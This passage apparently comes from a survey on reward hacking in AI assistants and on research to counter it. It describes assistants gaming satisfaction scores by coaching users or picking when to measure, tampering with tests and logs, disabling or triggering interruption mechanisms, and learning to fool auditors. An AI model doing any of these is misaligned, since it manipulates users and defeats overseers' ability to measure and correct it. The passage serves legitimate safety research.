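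As with a penalty for disagreement, the assistant could keep the measures in agreement either by helping people more or by coaching them to give cheerful answers. If the assistant also controls part of the measurement, it could do this more directly, for example by sending the questionnaire only on days when the person seems happy. Wang and colleagues classify this kind of behavior as exploiting the environment, along with rewriting tests and tampering with logs.

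Ignoring interrupted conversations in training does not solve the problem, because the assistant could then raise its average score by setting off the trigger whenever a conversation was going badly. Crediting the assistant with an estimate of the points it would have earned without the interruption removes the incentives both to avoid and to cause interruptions, but only if the estimate is accurate.

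The pessimistic agent offers partial protection. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event is of no use to it. If nobody has ever disabled the trigger, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would therefore have no reason to disable it. But coaching people to give cheerful answers might not be unprecedented, because assistants may already have done it in small ways.

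A developer could also reduce the reward for suspicious behavior without interrupting training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) multiplies the reward by an auditor's confidence that an answer is genuine, raised to a chosen power. If the power is 2, a reward of 10 falls to 8.1 at 90% confidence and to 0.1 at 10%. This rewards the model for fooling the auditor. To make the auditor harder to fool, the method first trains it against another model that is trained to evade it, then keeps the auditor fixed.

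Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, warn that interventions during training give models an incentive to hide reward hacking. They instead act before the main training run, using a few smaller runs to learn how reward hacking develops and simulate when it would become dominant under other training plans. With this method they found new orderings of the same coding tasks that let the model train for 96.6% longer without hacking. The model in the main run receives no signal from the detector, so it can't use that signal to learn to avoid detection. But the method predicts only hacking that a detector can catch, and hacking began at substantially different times even in repeated runs of the same plan.
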